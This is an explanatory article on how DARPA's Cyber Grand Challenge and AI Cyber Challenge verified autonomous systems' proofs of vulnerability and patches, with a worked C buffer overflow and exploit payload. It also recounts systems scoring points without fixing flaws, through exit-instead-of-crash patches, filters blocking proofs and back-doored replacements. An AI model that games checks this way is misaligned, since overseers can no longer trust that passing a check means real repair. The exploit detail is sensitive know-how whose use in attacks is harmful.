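# Proofs of vulnerability and tested patches: how the outputs of autonomous cyber systems are checked

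## What do autonomous bug-finding systems hand over, and why ask for evidence?

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a program that finds, proves and repairs security flaws in other software with no human help while it runs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used the term for the entrants in its Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016) and its AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025). In the first contest, a system handed over a repaired version of a program and an input that made the original misbehave. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the second contest, lists four possible outputs: a triggering input, a patch to the source code, a verdict on a SARIF report (a warning in a standard file format from a tool that inspects code without running it), and a bundle that links the outputs for one flaw.

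The organisers ran the inputs and the repaired programs and recorded what happened, without asking how a system had reached its result. That practice bears on the broader question of when people can use the output of a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

### One flaw, from input to repair

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an outsider can use to make the program do something its owner would forbid, such as revealing a password or running the outsider's own code. The C function below contains one.

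```c
int read_name(const uint8_t *msg, size_t size) {
    char name[16];
    if (size < 1 || msg[0] > size - 1) return -1;
    memcpy(name, msg + 1, msg[0]);
    return register_name(name, msg[0]);
}
```

The function receives a message of `size` bytes. The first byte gives the length of a name, and the name follows. Line 2 sets aside a buffer of sixteen bytes. Line 3 rejects an empty message, or one with fewer bytes than its first byte specifies. Line 4 copies the name into the buffer, and line 5 passes it to the rest of the program. No line compares the length with sixteen. One byte can hold any number up to 255, so a sender can write as many as 239 bytes past the end of the buffer.

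Mistakes with length fields are old and common. MITRE's *CWE-130*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers a related mistake, in which a program uses a length field that doesn't match the data it came with. The entry recommends, among other things, checking the length against the size of the buffer. The best-known case of this weakness is Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read server memory that could include private keys. Heartbleed went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years, until 2014, and by then it had exposed an estimated half million secure servers, according to DARPA (2016).

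One input that triggers the flaw in `read_name` is the number 17 followed by seventeen letter As, eighteen bytes in all. The function copies the seventeen letters into a space that holds sixteen. The result depends on what lies next in memory. The program may crash, meaning the operating system stops it for touching memory outside its bounds, or it may continue with one damaged byte and no visible error. An exploit is an input whose surplus bytes do something useful for the sender, such as replacing the address at which the program resumes when the function ends. Writing an exploit can take much more work than causing a crash, and a maintainer does not need one to see that line 4 is wrong.

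Because the damage can be silent, testers build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and report the error when it does something forbidden. The usual choice for C is AddressSanitizer, part of the LLVM compiler project. In nyxfault's *Fuzzing from Scratch with libFuzzer*, a programmer's tutorial with a nearly identical flaw, the tool printed "stack-buffer-overflow" (the stack is the region that holds a function's local variables), then "WRITE of size 17", then the function and line responsible. LLVM's documentation page, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of two times and states that the tool "does not produce false alarms", though elsewhere it says more mildly that false positives are not expected.

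Something must also carry the eighteen bytes to the function. A harness is a small program that does this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    read_name(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

Once a harness is in place, a machine can look for bad inputs by fuzzing, which means running the program on very many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. LLVM's *libFuzzer* alters sample inputs at random, keeps any altered input that reaches code no earlier input reached, and alters those in turn. When the sanitizer stops the program, the fuzzer saves the responsible input to a file. Anyone can then reproduce the failure by running the harness on that file, without fuzzing. Such a file is the simplest kind of proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that makes the target program fail in a way a machine can reproduce and recognise. The two contests differed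 on the exact form of a PoV.

The patch is one line, which goes just before the copy:

```c
    if (msg[0] > sizeof name) return -1;
```

With the patch, the eighteen-byte input makes the function return -1, and the sanitizer reports no error. It would also report no error if the patch deleted the whole body of the function and returned -1 every time. In *House Rules*, an account of the Cyber Grand Challenge by designers of its scoring, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) likewise point out that the easiest way to make a whole program perfectly secure is to make it do nothing. A repair therefore also has to pass functionality tests, which check that the program still does its job. One such test sends the number 5 followed by "Alice" and checks that "Alice" reaches `register_name`. A second sends a name of exactly sixteen letters, which the original handled correctly. The second test is needed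 because a patch that used `>=` instead of `>` would stop the overflow and accept "Alice" but reject every sixteen-letter name.

### The two competitions

DARPA's programme manager Mike Walker launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013 to show that machines could find and counter bugs at machine speed. DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) called the existing approach "effectively artisanal". The targets were compiled programs that the organisers had commissioned with flaws built in, so no entrant had seen them before. In the qualifying round of 2015, each system had 24 hours to analyse 131 of them. Seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, where each repaired its own copies of the programs and attacked its rivals' copies. The final had 96 rounds and lasted a little over nine hours, based on the start and end times in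 Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, ahead of TECHx's Xandra and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish. Mayhem then joined the human hackers' tournament at the DEF CON conference and, as Walker had predicted, finished last of fifteen, a result recorded by Communications of the ACM.

The AI Cyber Challenge moved from made-up programs to real ones. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, the US government's research agency for health, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed credits and technical help. Systems received the source code of open-source projects in C and Java, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines. The organisers planted flaws in this code. They wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on old flaws, to reduce the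 chance that a language model had seen the answers in training. Forty-two teams entered and seven advanced from the August 2024 semifinal, in which the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2025). In the final, each system had about 143 hours to work without human intervention. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced in August 2025 that the systems had found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 of those.

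Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits came second and Theori third. The ranking is a weak guide to which system analysed code best. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom are also at Georgia Tech, attribute most of the gap in points to stability, since some systems stalled or broke down partway through while Team Atlanta's kept working.

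### What a warning costs its reader

Both contests could have asked only for a list of suspect functions with a paragraph on each, which is roughly what many ordinary code-analysis tools return. For the function above, a system could write that `read_name` copies up to 255 bytes into a sixteen-byte buffer. The same description would be true of a program in which every caller of `read_name` has already rejected names longer than sixteen bytes, so that no outsider can reach the flaw. A person would have to read the callers to tell the two programs apart.

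How often that reading pays off depends mostly on how rare flaws are. Take an illustrative case, with round numbers that come from no real tool. A program has 10,000 functions, of which 20 are flawed. A detector catches 90% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It raises 18 true alarms (90% of 20) and about 499 false ones (5% of 9,980). The share of alarms that are real is then

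18 / (18 + 499) ≈ 3.5%.

If a maintainer needs half an hour to settle each alarm, the 517 alarms take about 258 hours, or more than six working weeks. That is over fourteen hours of reading for each real flaw. Even a detector that missed nothing would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 3.9%. To make even half of the alarms real, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.18%, or roughly one sound function in 550. That rate would be very hard to reach by judging code without running it.

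Maintainers do see similar ratios. In daniel.haxx.se's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), the maintainer of curl wrote that by early July about 5% of that year's security reports had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. The similarity to 3.5% is partly coincidence, since people choose which reports to send, and he classed only about a fifth of the submissions as AI slop. According to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the confirmed share has been back at 15 to 16% since March 2026, and more of the remaining reports point to ordinary bugs. Nearly every report is now made with AI assistance, and reports arrive at about twice the 2025 rate. Better tools have improved the odds, but about five in six reports still describe no vulnerability, and someone has to read them to find that out.

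If the detector may raise an alarm only when it can attach an input that makes the program fail under a sanitizer, the false alarms on the 499 sound functions never reach a person. No such input exists for those functions, provided that the harness calls each one as the real program would. Some of the 18 true alarms are lost too, because constructing an input that triggers a bug is harder than recognizing that a function looks wrong. If the system succeeds for 12 of the 18, again an illustrative figure, the maintainer receives 12 real reports and can confirm each with a single run of the harness.

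Requiring evidence means that the other six flaws remain in the program without anyone knowing about them. Such flaws also occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues describe vulnerabilities that are easy to identify but hard to trigger, and three of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge built their systems to write patches for suspected flaws without any triggering input. All three limited the number of these patches and delayed submitting them, because the risk of a wrong patch was higher without a run to check it against. An evidence rule therefore accepts some missed flaws in order to avoid false reports. This suits a maintainer with little time and a long queue, but it suits an attacker's target less well, because someone may later find a PoV for a flaw that has none today.

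In return, the rule allows a bug to be checked regardless of how it was found. The replay gives the same result whether the eighteen bytes came from random mutation, a language model or a lucky guess. Price and colleagues wanted this for the Cyber Grand Challenge. Their scoring neither required nor forbade any way of finding a bug, and it could not rely on expert judgement, since there would be far too many submissions to assess by hand. They called an input that makes the program misbehave the "most indisputable" way to prove that a vulnerability exists. This matters more now because the systems that produce the outputs have become harder to inspect. Team Atlanta's system ran eight different patch-writing agents side by side. Another finalist, Fuzzing Brain, used 23 separate strategies, and language models wrote over 90% of the system's own code. A maintainer would learn little from reading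 all that about whether a given input crashes curl, but could find out in moments by running the input.

No single run can show that a patch is correct. The eighteen bytes are enough to show that `read_name` has a flaw, but when the sanitizer reports nothing after the repair, that shows only that those bytes no longer trigger the flaw.

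## How did a system prove a vulnerability in the Cyber Grand Challenge?

The Cyber Grand Challenge changed its standard of proof between the qualifying round of 2015 and the final of 2016. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), the organisers would not formally define a software flaw. They counted a flaw as proven when an input from the network produced an effect that their instruments could detect. Their choice of effect therefore determined which flaws a system could prove.

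### The qualifying round: a crash

In the qualifying round, a PoV was an XML script describing an exchange with the target. It succeeded if the target crashed with a segmentation fault (a forbidden memory access) or an illegal instruction fault (an attempt to run bytes that are not valid code). The eighteen-byte message for `read_name` might have failed this test, since its one stray byte does not always cause a crash. A message of a hundred letter As would very probably have passed. The extra letters would overwrite the address where the program resumes after the function ends, and the program would jump to an address made of As.

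One competitor asked how DARPA would prove that every accepted PoV could let an attacker run code of their choice. DARPA replied that it neither claimed this nor intended to prove it, since the effects of vulnerabilities range from stopping a service to running code.

A crash also doesn't identify the flaw behind it. A system that had found one overflow could submit it thousands of times with different letters in the input, and the organisers could not easily distinguish this from proving many separate flaws, which is harder. Telling them apart would have taken human judgement, so the organisers scored only one PoV for each program.

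### Type 1: control of the processor

In the final, a proof of vulnerability (PoV) was a compiled program. The organisers ran it for at most fifteen seconds. It had a network connection to a rival's copy of the target and a separate channel to the referee, the organisers' scoring software. The official walk-through, *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* (CFE was the contest's abbreviation for the final), specifies the messages on that channel for two kinds of proof, Type 1 and Type 2.

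A Type 1 proof of vulnerability shows that an attacker can control which instruction the processor runs next. The processor keeps the address of that instruction in a register called the instruction pointer, and keeps the values it is working on in general-purpose registers. The proof must crash the target with values the referee chose in the instruction pointer and one general-purpose register.

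Suppose that `read_name` were part of a target in the final, and that the compiler had laid out its memory in the simplest way. The sixteen-byte buffer comes first, then four bytes that preserve the caller's value of a register named ebp, then the four-byte address at which the caller resumes. On its way out, the function loads the last two back into the processor. In simplified C, a PoV would do this:

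```c
to_referee(1);             // this is a Type 1 proof
to_referee(0xBABABABA);    // bits to control in the instruction pointer
to_referee(0xD5D5D5D5);    // bits to control in the register
to_referee(5);             // the register: number 5 is ebp
ip  = from_referee();      // values that the referee picks now
reg = from_referee();
to_target(24, "AAAAAAAAAAAAAAAA", reg, ip);
```

The numbers on lines 2 and 3 are 32-bit masks, in which each 1 marks a bit that the PoV must control. Both masks are samples from the walk-through, and each marks exactly twenty bits. A PoV that sends a mask marking fewer than twenty fails immediately. Line 4 selects one of eight registers by its number. The referee sends the two values only after these four messages.

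The last line sends 25 bytes to the target. The first byte, the number 24, gives the length of the name. The next sixteen bytes are letters that fill the buffer, and the last eight overwrite the stored register value and the return address. When the function ends, ebp holds `reg`, and the processor tries to run code at address `ip`, finds none, and faults. The referee then compares the marked bits in ebp and the instruction pointer with the values it sent.

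Masks let a PoV prove flaws that give only partial control. For instance, if a target cleared the top bit of every byte it received, an attacker could set at most 28 of the 32 bits of an address. The PoV could still pass by marking 20 of those 28 bits in its mask.

### Type 2: four bytes of a secret page

A Type 2 proof shows that an outsider can read memory that the program should keep private. For every connection, the organisers' software filled one page of the target's memory, called the flag page, with 4,096 fresh pseudo-random bytes. *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, the guide for the contractors who wrote the targets, gives the page's fixed address as 0x4347C000.

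The PoV starts by sending the referee the number 2. The referee replies with the address of the page, its size, and how many consecutive bytes the PoV must obtain, which was four in the final. The PoV then attacks the target by any method it can and sends the referee that many consecutive bytes from anywhere in the page. The target need not crash, since a server with a flaw like Heartbleed keeps running normally when the flaw is exploited.

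Everyone knew the page's address and only its contents were secret, so defenders could watch for traffic that referred to it. Price and colleagues report that the few network filters teams installed cut off any session containing data that resembled a reference to the page. Such a filter can block a proof without fixing the flaw. Blanking the page in a replacement binary was riskier, because the organisers encouraged program authors to use its contents in the program's ordinary work, for example as a list of passwords or the map of a maze. They also gave a copy of the page to the poller, the automated client that tested whether programs still worked, to check against.

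### The chance of passing by luck

The sizes of the masks and the page fix the chance of an undeserved pass. Take a PoV that can crash the target but controls nothing about the crash. The referee's values are random, so each marked bit agrees with whatever the crash leaves behind half of the time. With two masks of the minimum size, the chance that every marked bit agrees is

(1/2)^20 × (1/2)^20 = 1/2^40,

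or about one in 1.1 trillion.

This figure depends on the PoV having to choose its masks before it sees the values. If it could choose them afterward, it could mark only the bits that happened to agree. Two random 32-bit numbers agree in at least 20 bits about 10.8% of the time, so an uncontrolled crash would then pass about 1.2% of the time.

For a Type 2 proof, the referee accepted any four consecutive bytes from a 4,096-byte page. The page contains 4,093 such runs, so a blind guess had a chance of about 4,093 in 2^32, or one in 1.05 million. If the referee had required the four bytes at one set position, the chance would have been one in 2^32, or about one in 4.3 billion.

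When one team's system had no working PoV for a target, it submitted random values, and Price and colleagues record that one of them was correct. The rules allowed ten throws per round at each rival's copy of each program. With six rivals, at most 30 programs in play at once and 96 rounds, a single team could make no more than about 173,000 guesses. With that many guesses, the chance of at least one being correct was about 15%. If the referee had accepted only values from one position in the page, the chance would have been about one in 25,000. The correct guess did not help with later throws, because the page changed with every connection and a PoV could not save anything from one throw to the next.

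Fresh values also defeat copying. A recording of a successful Type 1 attack contains the old address and register value, so replaying it crashes the target with those values when the referee is checking for new ones. Four bytes copied from an earlier flag page are no more likely to match the current page than a random guess.

A rival could still reuse an attack's method, because each system received a copy of the traffic sent to its own programs. A system that worked out which bytes of the attack held the address could write its own PoV. For some Type 2 attacks, it would only need to send the same request and read the new secret from the reply. A PoV made this way proves the vulnerability, since it works only if the program under attack has the flaw.

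The arithmetic assumes that nobody could predict or rig the referee's values. DARPA derived the random numbers for the final, including the flag pages, from one master seed. On 10 June 2016 it published a cryptographic hash of a secret phrase, which committed it to the phrase without revealing it. Each finalist had until 17 June to send a phrase of its own, and the seed combined hashes of all eight phrases, including DARPA's. No team could compute the seed without DARPA's phrase, and DARPA could not change its phrase after seeing the others. It promised to publish the phrase after the final so that anyone could recompute the seed. Price and colleagues also wanted a rerun of any round with the same inputs to give the same scores, and the known seed helped with this.

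### Why a crash was no longer enough

Crashes would have been much easier to test, because the operating system reports them without any masks, secret pages or negotiation. According to Price and colleagues, Type 1 modelled running an attacker's code on a remote machine, and Type 2 modelled stealing secrets.

The contest's platform suggests a further reason why the final, unlike the qualifying round, gave no credit for proving flaws that could only crash a program. The platform started a new copy of the target for each connection and discarded it when the connection ended, so a crash cut off only the attacker. On an ordinary server, where one process may serve thousands of people, the same crash could take the service away from all of them.

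Demanding control also made proofs harder to produce. In the final, the systems proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 targets. The rule on proof was not the only reason, since DARPA had also told the people who wrote the targets to make them more difficult, and rivals could repair their copies during play.

There is some evidence that the proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) were close to real attacks. One team's PoVs ran code inside a rival's program, collected the secret bytes, and then sent the program into an endless loop to slow down everything else on the rival's machine. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this changed any scores.

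Another episode shows why the organisers had to run PoVs themselves to decide whether they worked. One team deliberately added a buffer overflow to most of its replacement binaries. The overflow was easy to find and exploit in common analysis environments, but on the final's hardware the program could never reach it, because an instruction that identifies the processor behaved differently there. Several rivals wrote PoVs for the fake flaw, none of which could succeed. If the contest had accepted crash logs from the competitors' own machines, the flaw would have looked real.

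### A flaw with no memory corruption

A Type 2 proof needs no crash, so it can also demonstrate flaws that the qualifying round's test could not detect. CROMU_00063, which Joe Rogers of the contractor Cromulence wrote for the final, contains such a flaw. It imitates a small network with three cooperating programs: a switch that accepts packets from outside, a router that passes packets between two halves of the network, and a server.

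One of the server's services generates passwords of ten syllables, using bytes of the flag page to pick each syllable from a list of 256. A byte has 256 possible values, so anyone who knows the list can turn each syllable back into a byte.

The service takes the bytes at a regular interval set by the last two bits of the sender's local address. It takes every fourth byte if those bits are 00 and every fifth if they are 01. In ordinary use the router replaces the sender's address with its own when it forwards a packet, so a client cannot vary the interval.

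Packets inside the network also carry a tag that identifies which half of the network they belong to. The switch doesn't properly check this tag on packets from outside, so a client can put the server's tag on its own packet, bypass the router, and reach the server with any sender address it chooses. It can then request passwords under several addresses and collect bytes at several intervals until it has four consecutive bytes.

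If, for example, every series starts at the beginning of the page and the two remaining endings give intervals of six and seven, the second syllables of the four series reveal bytes 4, 5, 6 and 7, counting from zero. The client has to make all its requests over one connection, because a new connection brings a new page.

This attack exploits a mistake in the network's logic, a missing check on a tag. It doesn't write past the end of a buffer or crash a program, and the password service performs every read of the flag page by design, so AddressSanitizer would report nothing. A machine can detect the mistake only because the secret has a known value that the referee can compare.

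Maxwell Koo of Narf Industries wrote a simpler example, a program that tests whether strings fit a pattern. One of its actions picks a byte of the flag page and lets the user guess its value as a number. A client that halves the range with each guess needs about eight guesses to find one byte and about 32 to find four.

Rogers rated the tag flaw medium to discover, hard to prove and easy to fix. The organisers knew a proof was possible because authors had to supply a working PoV for every flaw they planted. The record of the final that accompanies Rogers's description lists more than 300 attempts on CROMU_00063 over 24 rounds, by four of the seven systems, and all failed. Two systems attacked all six rivals in every round. Since a failed attempt carried no penalty, many of these may have been generic. The program also contained a planted overflow in a table of addresses, which no system proved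 either.

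## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge test that a repaired program still worked?

In the final, each system defended its own copy of every target by submitting a replacement binary, a repaired version of the compiled program. The organisers ran the replacement, checked its answers and measured the resources it used, without reading the repair or asking which flaw it addressed. They combined the results into an availability score between 0 and 1, and multiplied the system's other scores for that program by it.

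### Pollers

Whoever wrote a target also wrote its poller, which used the program as an ordinary user would. A poll consisted of inputs to send and the logic for deciding whether the replies were correct. Together, the polls served as a specification that a machine could check the program against.

*Submitting a Challenge Binary* required each author to supply software that could generate at least a million distinct polls and cover every major feature of the program. Authors could not write polls by hand or get the expected answers by running the target, so the generator had to work out the answers separately. A large supply was useful because the systems saw most polls in their network traffic, and a replacement that only stored old replies would have failed on new polls. Authors could also delay the polls for some features until later rounds, so a replacement that dropped a feature might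 pass at first and fail later.

According to DARPA's *Event FAQ*, each system received the percentages of polls of its own programs that succeeded, timed out, could not connect, and failed because the program misbehaved. The share of successful polls determined the functionality score. Price and colleagues report that the score fell faster than the share of polls passed, so a replacement that passed half of its polls received less than half of the full score.

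### The cost of a repair

A repair can keep every answer right and still make a program too slow or too large to use. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gave competitors these formulas for estimating the costs:

time overhead = (replacement's processor time / reference's processor time) − 1

memory overhead = ½ × (ratio of peak memory + ratio of minor page faults) − 1

file-size overhead = (replacement's size / reference's size) − 1

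A minor page fault typically occurs when a program first accesses a page of memory. Each system's repair was compared with the organisers' own repaired version of the program, so a system was not penalised for overhead that a good repair made unavoidable. The final added a fourth measure, elapsed time on the poller's machine, to capture any delay from a network filter, which was a set of rules that inspected traffic on its way to the program.

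Only the largest of the four overheads counted, and file size counted at a quarter of its value. For example, a replacement that ran 3% slower and was 40% larger had an overhead of 10%, all from its size. An overhead of up to 5% did not lower the performance score, so a file could grow by 20% without penalty. Above 5%, the score fell steeply. In the qualifying round, which allowed 10%, it reached zero at an overhead of 100%. Availability was the lower of the performance and functionality scores, so a replacement could not make up for wrong answers by being fast.

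The organisers did not specify what they measured, partly because they feared that a full description would help teams game the score. Teams had to infer it from practice matches. Price and colleagues later judged withholding the details a mistake, since some teams modelled the overhead wrongly.

### Why the terms multiply

For each program in each round, a system scored

availability × security × evaluation × 100.

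Security was 2 if no rival proved a vulnerability in the system's copy during that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by one sixth for each of the six rivals whose copy the system proved vulnerable. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* lists the maximum values as 1 for availability, 2 for security and 2 for evaluation, for a maximum of 400 points per program per round.

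A system that submitted a replacement program also scored zero for that program in the next round, because its copy was down while rivals inspected the new version. The replacement went into service the round after that.

Suppose a program stays in play for ten rounds, the shortest run DARPA planned. The system makes no attacks, so its evaluation is 1. It submits a replacement in round 2, scores nothing in round 3, and fields the replacement from round 4 onward. The table compares four choices, first for the case where a rival can attack the original program in every round from round 4, and then for the case where nobody ever attacks it. Every replacement resists all attacks.

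| Choice | Original attacked from round 4 | Original never attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the original alone | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| Field a perfect replacement | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Field a slow replacement, availability 0.45 | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| Field a replacement that never answers | 400 | 400 |

The slow replacement earns 0.45 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 90 points a round, while the original earns 100 even under attack. A replacement that fails half of its polls also earns less than 100, because its availability is below 0.5. Once the lost round is included, a secure replacement in this example needs an availability above 0.64 to earn more than the vulnerable original. If nobody attacks, even a perfect replacement earns 200 points less than the original would have.

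Because the organisers multiplied the three terms, a system also earned nothing for a program it had switched off. If they had added the terms, a program that never answered would have earned 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 a round, the same as a working program under attack (1 + 1 + 1). Under multiplication, the working program earned 100 points. The zero also cancelled any reward for attacking, so a system could not shut down its own copy and score only by attacking rivals.

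The product penalizes small breakages less. A secure replacement with an availability of 0.9 earns 180 points a round, compared with 100 for an original under attack. A system could therefore gain points by deleting a flawed feature that few polls used. The AI Cyber Challenge later banned such repairs.

### Programs built to break cheap repairs

A replacement program could defeat a Type 2 proof by erasing the secret flag page, because the proof has to read four bytes of that page. The instructions to authors therefore specified that a replacement should fail measurably if it corrupted the page's legitimate use.

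In CROMU_00063, the simulated network with the password service, a replacement program could fill the page with zeros. Each byte would then select the same syllable, and every password would be that syllable repeated ten times. The attack would yield nothing, but the poller, which has the page's real contents, would reject the passwords.

Ben Schmidt of the contractor Narf Industries filled NRFIN_00052, a program for managing parking lots, with integer overflows, in which a result too large for its storage wraps round to a small number. In a 32-bit program, for example, 4,294,967,290 + 16 gives 10. Most of the overflows are harmless, and some of the correct answers that the pollers check for depend on them, so a patch that prevented every overflow would break the program.

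The dangerous overflow is in the program's version of malloc, the function that hands out memory. If an outsider makes the program request a suitably large block, the calculated size wraps round to a small number, so malloc reserves too little memory and the program writes past the end of it.

A system could try to repair the program by stopping it whenever any number wraps. That would remove the vulnerability but also break the behaviour that the pollers test. Schmidt warned that this would make compiler options that check all integer arithmetic problematic. To keep its availability, a system had to find the one overflow that made the program vulnerable or replace malloc altogether. The archive's page on NRFIN_00052 lists attacks but not polls, so it doesn't show whether any replacement program broke this behaviour.

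### Replacements that cost more than they saved

Mechanical Phish, which came third, replaced nearly every program. Its makers expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that systems had crashed in the qualifying round, but only about a quarter were exploited in the final. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that the system generated replacements for 78 programs and had to withdraw 17 of them (about 22%), 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it too much. In tests on older programs before the final, under 2% of replacements had failed.

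Because of those good results, the team had dropped thorough testing during the final. Mechanical Phish checked only that a replacement did not crash on a few fixed inputs, such as the letter B or a newline, and a program can pass that check while answering every real request wrongly. The team estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to the rounds of downtime alone. It also recalculated its score under other strategies, assuming that its rivals would have played the same way. If it had never replaced a program, it would have scored 267,065 instead of 254,452 and finished second. If it had replaced programs only after launching its own attacks on them, it would have scored 271,506, enough to beat Mayhem's 270,042.

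The measurements were also noisy. In a program's first round, before anyone could replace it, every team ran the same binary, yet average availability ranged from 0.9824 for Shellphish to 0.9985 for the highest team. Each team's programs also shared one machine. When Mechanical Phish replaced NRFIN_00066 in round 39, the measured performance of all its earlier replacements dropped sharply for two rounds. The system withdrew all of them and lost points for the downtime. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) extracted its scores from the archived data. It scored 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 in rounds 40 to 42, while a system that did nothing would have scored 2,900 in each.

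Price and colleagues describe another system that replaced a program only after signs of an attack and then never changed it again, even when feedback from the pollers showed that the replacement had zero availability. At the last minute, the system's developers had removed the code that responded to poor availability.

ForAllSecure had taken into account what a team lost by replacing a program. Alex Rebert, who led the team, told Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that Mayhem tried to predict which programs rivals would exploit. If it found a flaw within seconds, for example, it assumed that others would too. It also sent rivals inputs that crashed their programs without proving a vulnerability, to get them to waste a round on a repair. Team Shellphish counted only ten programs that Mayhem replaced. Mayhem won even though a technical fault later stopped it from submitting anything.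 In fuzyll's table, its score for each round from 71 to 94 is exactly what an idle system would have earned.

By fuzyll's calculation, a system that did nothing for the whole final would have scored 258,500 points and come third. Team Shellphish estimated 255,678 points, also third place. Both figures may be too high, because systems may have held back PoVs that no longer worked against repaired rivals but would have worked against an idle one.

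An idle system could do so well partly because the final never tested replacements against the authors' PoVs. In the qualifying round, a replacement that blocked none of them scored zero. The organisers dropped this test because they expected replacements to change in response to attacks, and the authors' PoVs would probably have stopped working after the first round. The final therefore gave full security marks to any program that nobody successfully attacked, even if its flaw was still there. Price and colleagues suggest that using the authors' PoVs would have given teams more reason to defend their programs.

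### Defences that left the flaw in place

Even the qualifying round's stricter test had a gap, because it detected only crashes. Team Shellphish examined the replacement programs from that round and found that at least one qualifying team had changed each crashing instruction into a call that ended the program. An orderly exit is not a crash, so the replacement earned points for security. The polls did not prevent this either, because a program that exits only on unusual input can still handle ordinary requests.

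In the final, many teams used generic hardening, which makes a program harder to exploit even if the team hasn't found its flaws. Mechanical Phish relied on it almost entirely, because its makers had not finished the part that would repair specific flaws. One of its measures scrambled the return address saved on the stack with a random number and unscrambled it just before use. If `read_name` had this protection, a long name would still overflow the buffer and overwrite the address, but the attacker could no longer choose where the program went next. A Type 1 proof, which must control the processor, would therefore fail. Another measure stopped a program from sending any four consecutive bytes of the flag page. That blocks a simple Type 2 proof, but it would not have stopped the leak in CROMU_00063, where the server sends syllables instead of the bytes themselves.

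The organisers hoped that performance penalties would push teams towards repairing the flaw itself, but many targets were so small that a single extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero. To reduce this effect, the organisers padded each program with a PDF file and an unnecessary calculation over its contents. Teams learned to remove both and used the freed resources for generic defences. Mechanical Phish also optimised the code of its replacements, which often brought the overall overhead to zero.

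Some defences did not hold. CodeJitsu proved the flaw in NRFIN_00052 against all six rivals in round 73. Its PoV failed against Disekt's copy in round 74, possibly because that copy was down for replacement. It then succeeded in every round from 75 to 86, even though the archive marks the copy as defended. This failure showed in the security score because CodeJitsu kept attacking.

Jordan Wiens's *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017) describes how one system came to install a filter against the secret page's address. A rival first attacked a stack overflow with a PoV that injected code to read the secret page and disguised the page's address. The defender replaced the program with a version that refused to run code from the stack. The attacker then rebuilt its PoV from pieces of code already in the program, but this version sent the page's address undisguised. The defender installed a filter that blocked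 traffic containing the first several bytes of the address, and the attack stopped working.

The overflow was still in the program, so an attacker that found another way to disguise the address could have exploited it again. A Type 1 proof would not have needed the address. The filter passed as a defence because the referee checked only whether a PoV succeeded. Wiens cautions that nobody knows why the two systems acted as they did, since observers could see only their actions.

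Only two teams used filters, largely because the effect on performance was hard to predict. A filter added to elapsed time, and an overloaded filter slowed every program its team was defending. One competitor asked for a separate filtering device for each program, but DARPA refused, saying that defenders of real networks face the same limits.

Several teams also added back doors to their replacements to punish any rival that copied them. Mechanical Phish's back door opened only if a visitor's first four bytes matched a set sequence and the visitor then answered a puzzle, so a poll that began with other bytes could not reveal it. No rival ran a replacement with a back door during the final, and Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that another team's repair had accidentally introduced.

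## What counted as proof in the AI Cyber Challenge?

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a crash was enough to prove a vulnerability, as it had been in the 2015 qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash". The final of the Cyber Grand Challenge had required a system to take control of its target's processor or read the secret page.

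This definition included flaws that can only stop a service, which had earned nothing in 2016, but excluded any flaw that no harness could reach, however serious. Zhang and colleagues count 301 harnesses across the 24 scored projects, spread very unevenly, with 55 for the network-traffic library ndpi and one for the video decoder dav1d. Five more challenges had no harnesses, and the organisers gave no points for work on them.

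### What a system sent

A proof of vulnerability (PoV) consisted of input bytes and a short set of instructions for running them. If `read_name` had been part of a challenge, a system could have proved its flaw with a submission like this one, in which the challenge and harness names are invented:

```
challenge      name-service
harness        read_name_fuzzer
sanitizer      address
engine         libfuzzer
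architecture   x86_64
data           11 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41
```

The last line holds the eighteen bytes from the earlier example in hexadecimal, where 11 is the number 17 and 41 is the letter A. The harness line names the program that receives those bytes. The sanitizer line names the checks to build into that program, and `address` stands for AddressSanitizer. Every submission used the same engine and architecture. DARPA kept the architecture field only so that later versions could support other processors.

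This format has no random element, so an input copied from another team would have passed in 2025. In 2016, the referee's fresh values had guarded against copying. The 2025 organisers instead kept the systems apart by letting each one reach only the organisers' server, approved language models and whatever it needed to build and run the harnesses during the round. They did not need to guard against lucky guesses, because a random input that crashes the program also exposes a flaw.

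### From submission to audit

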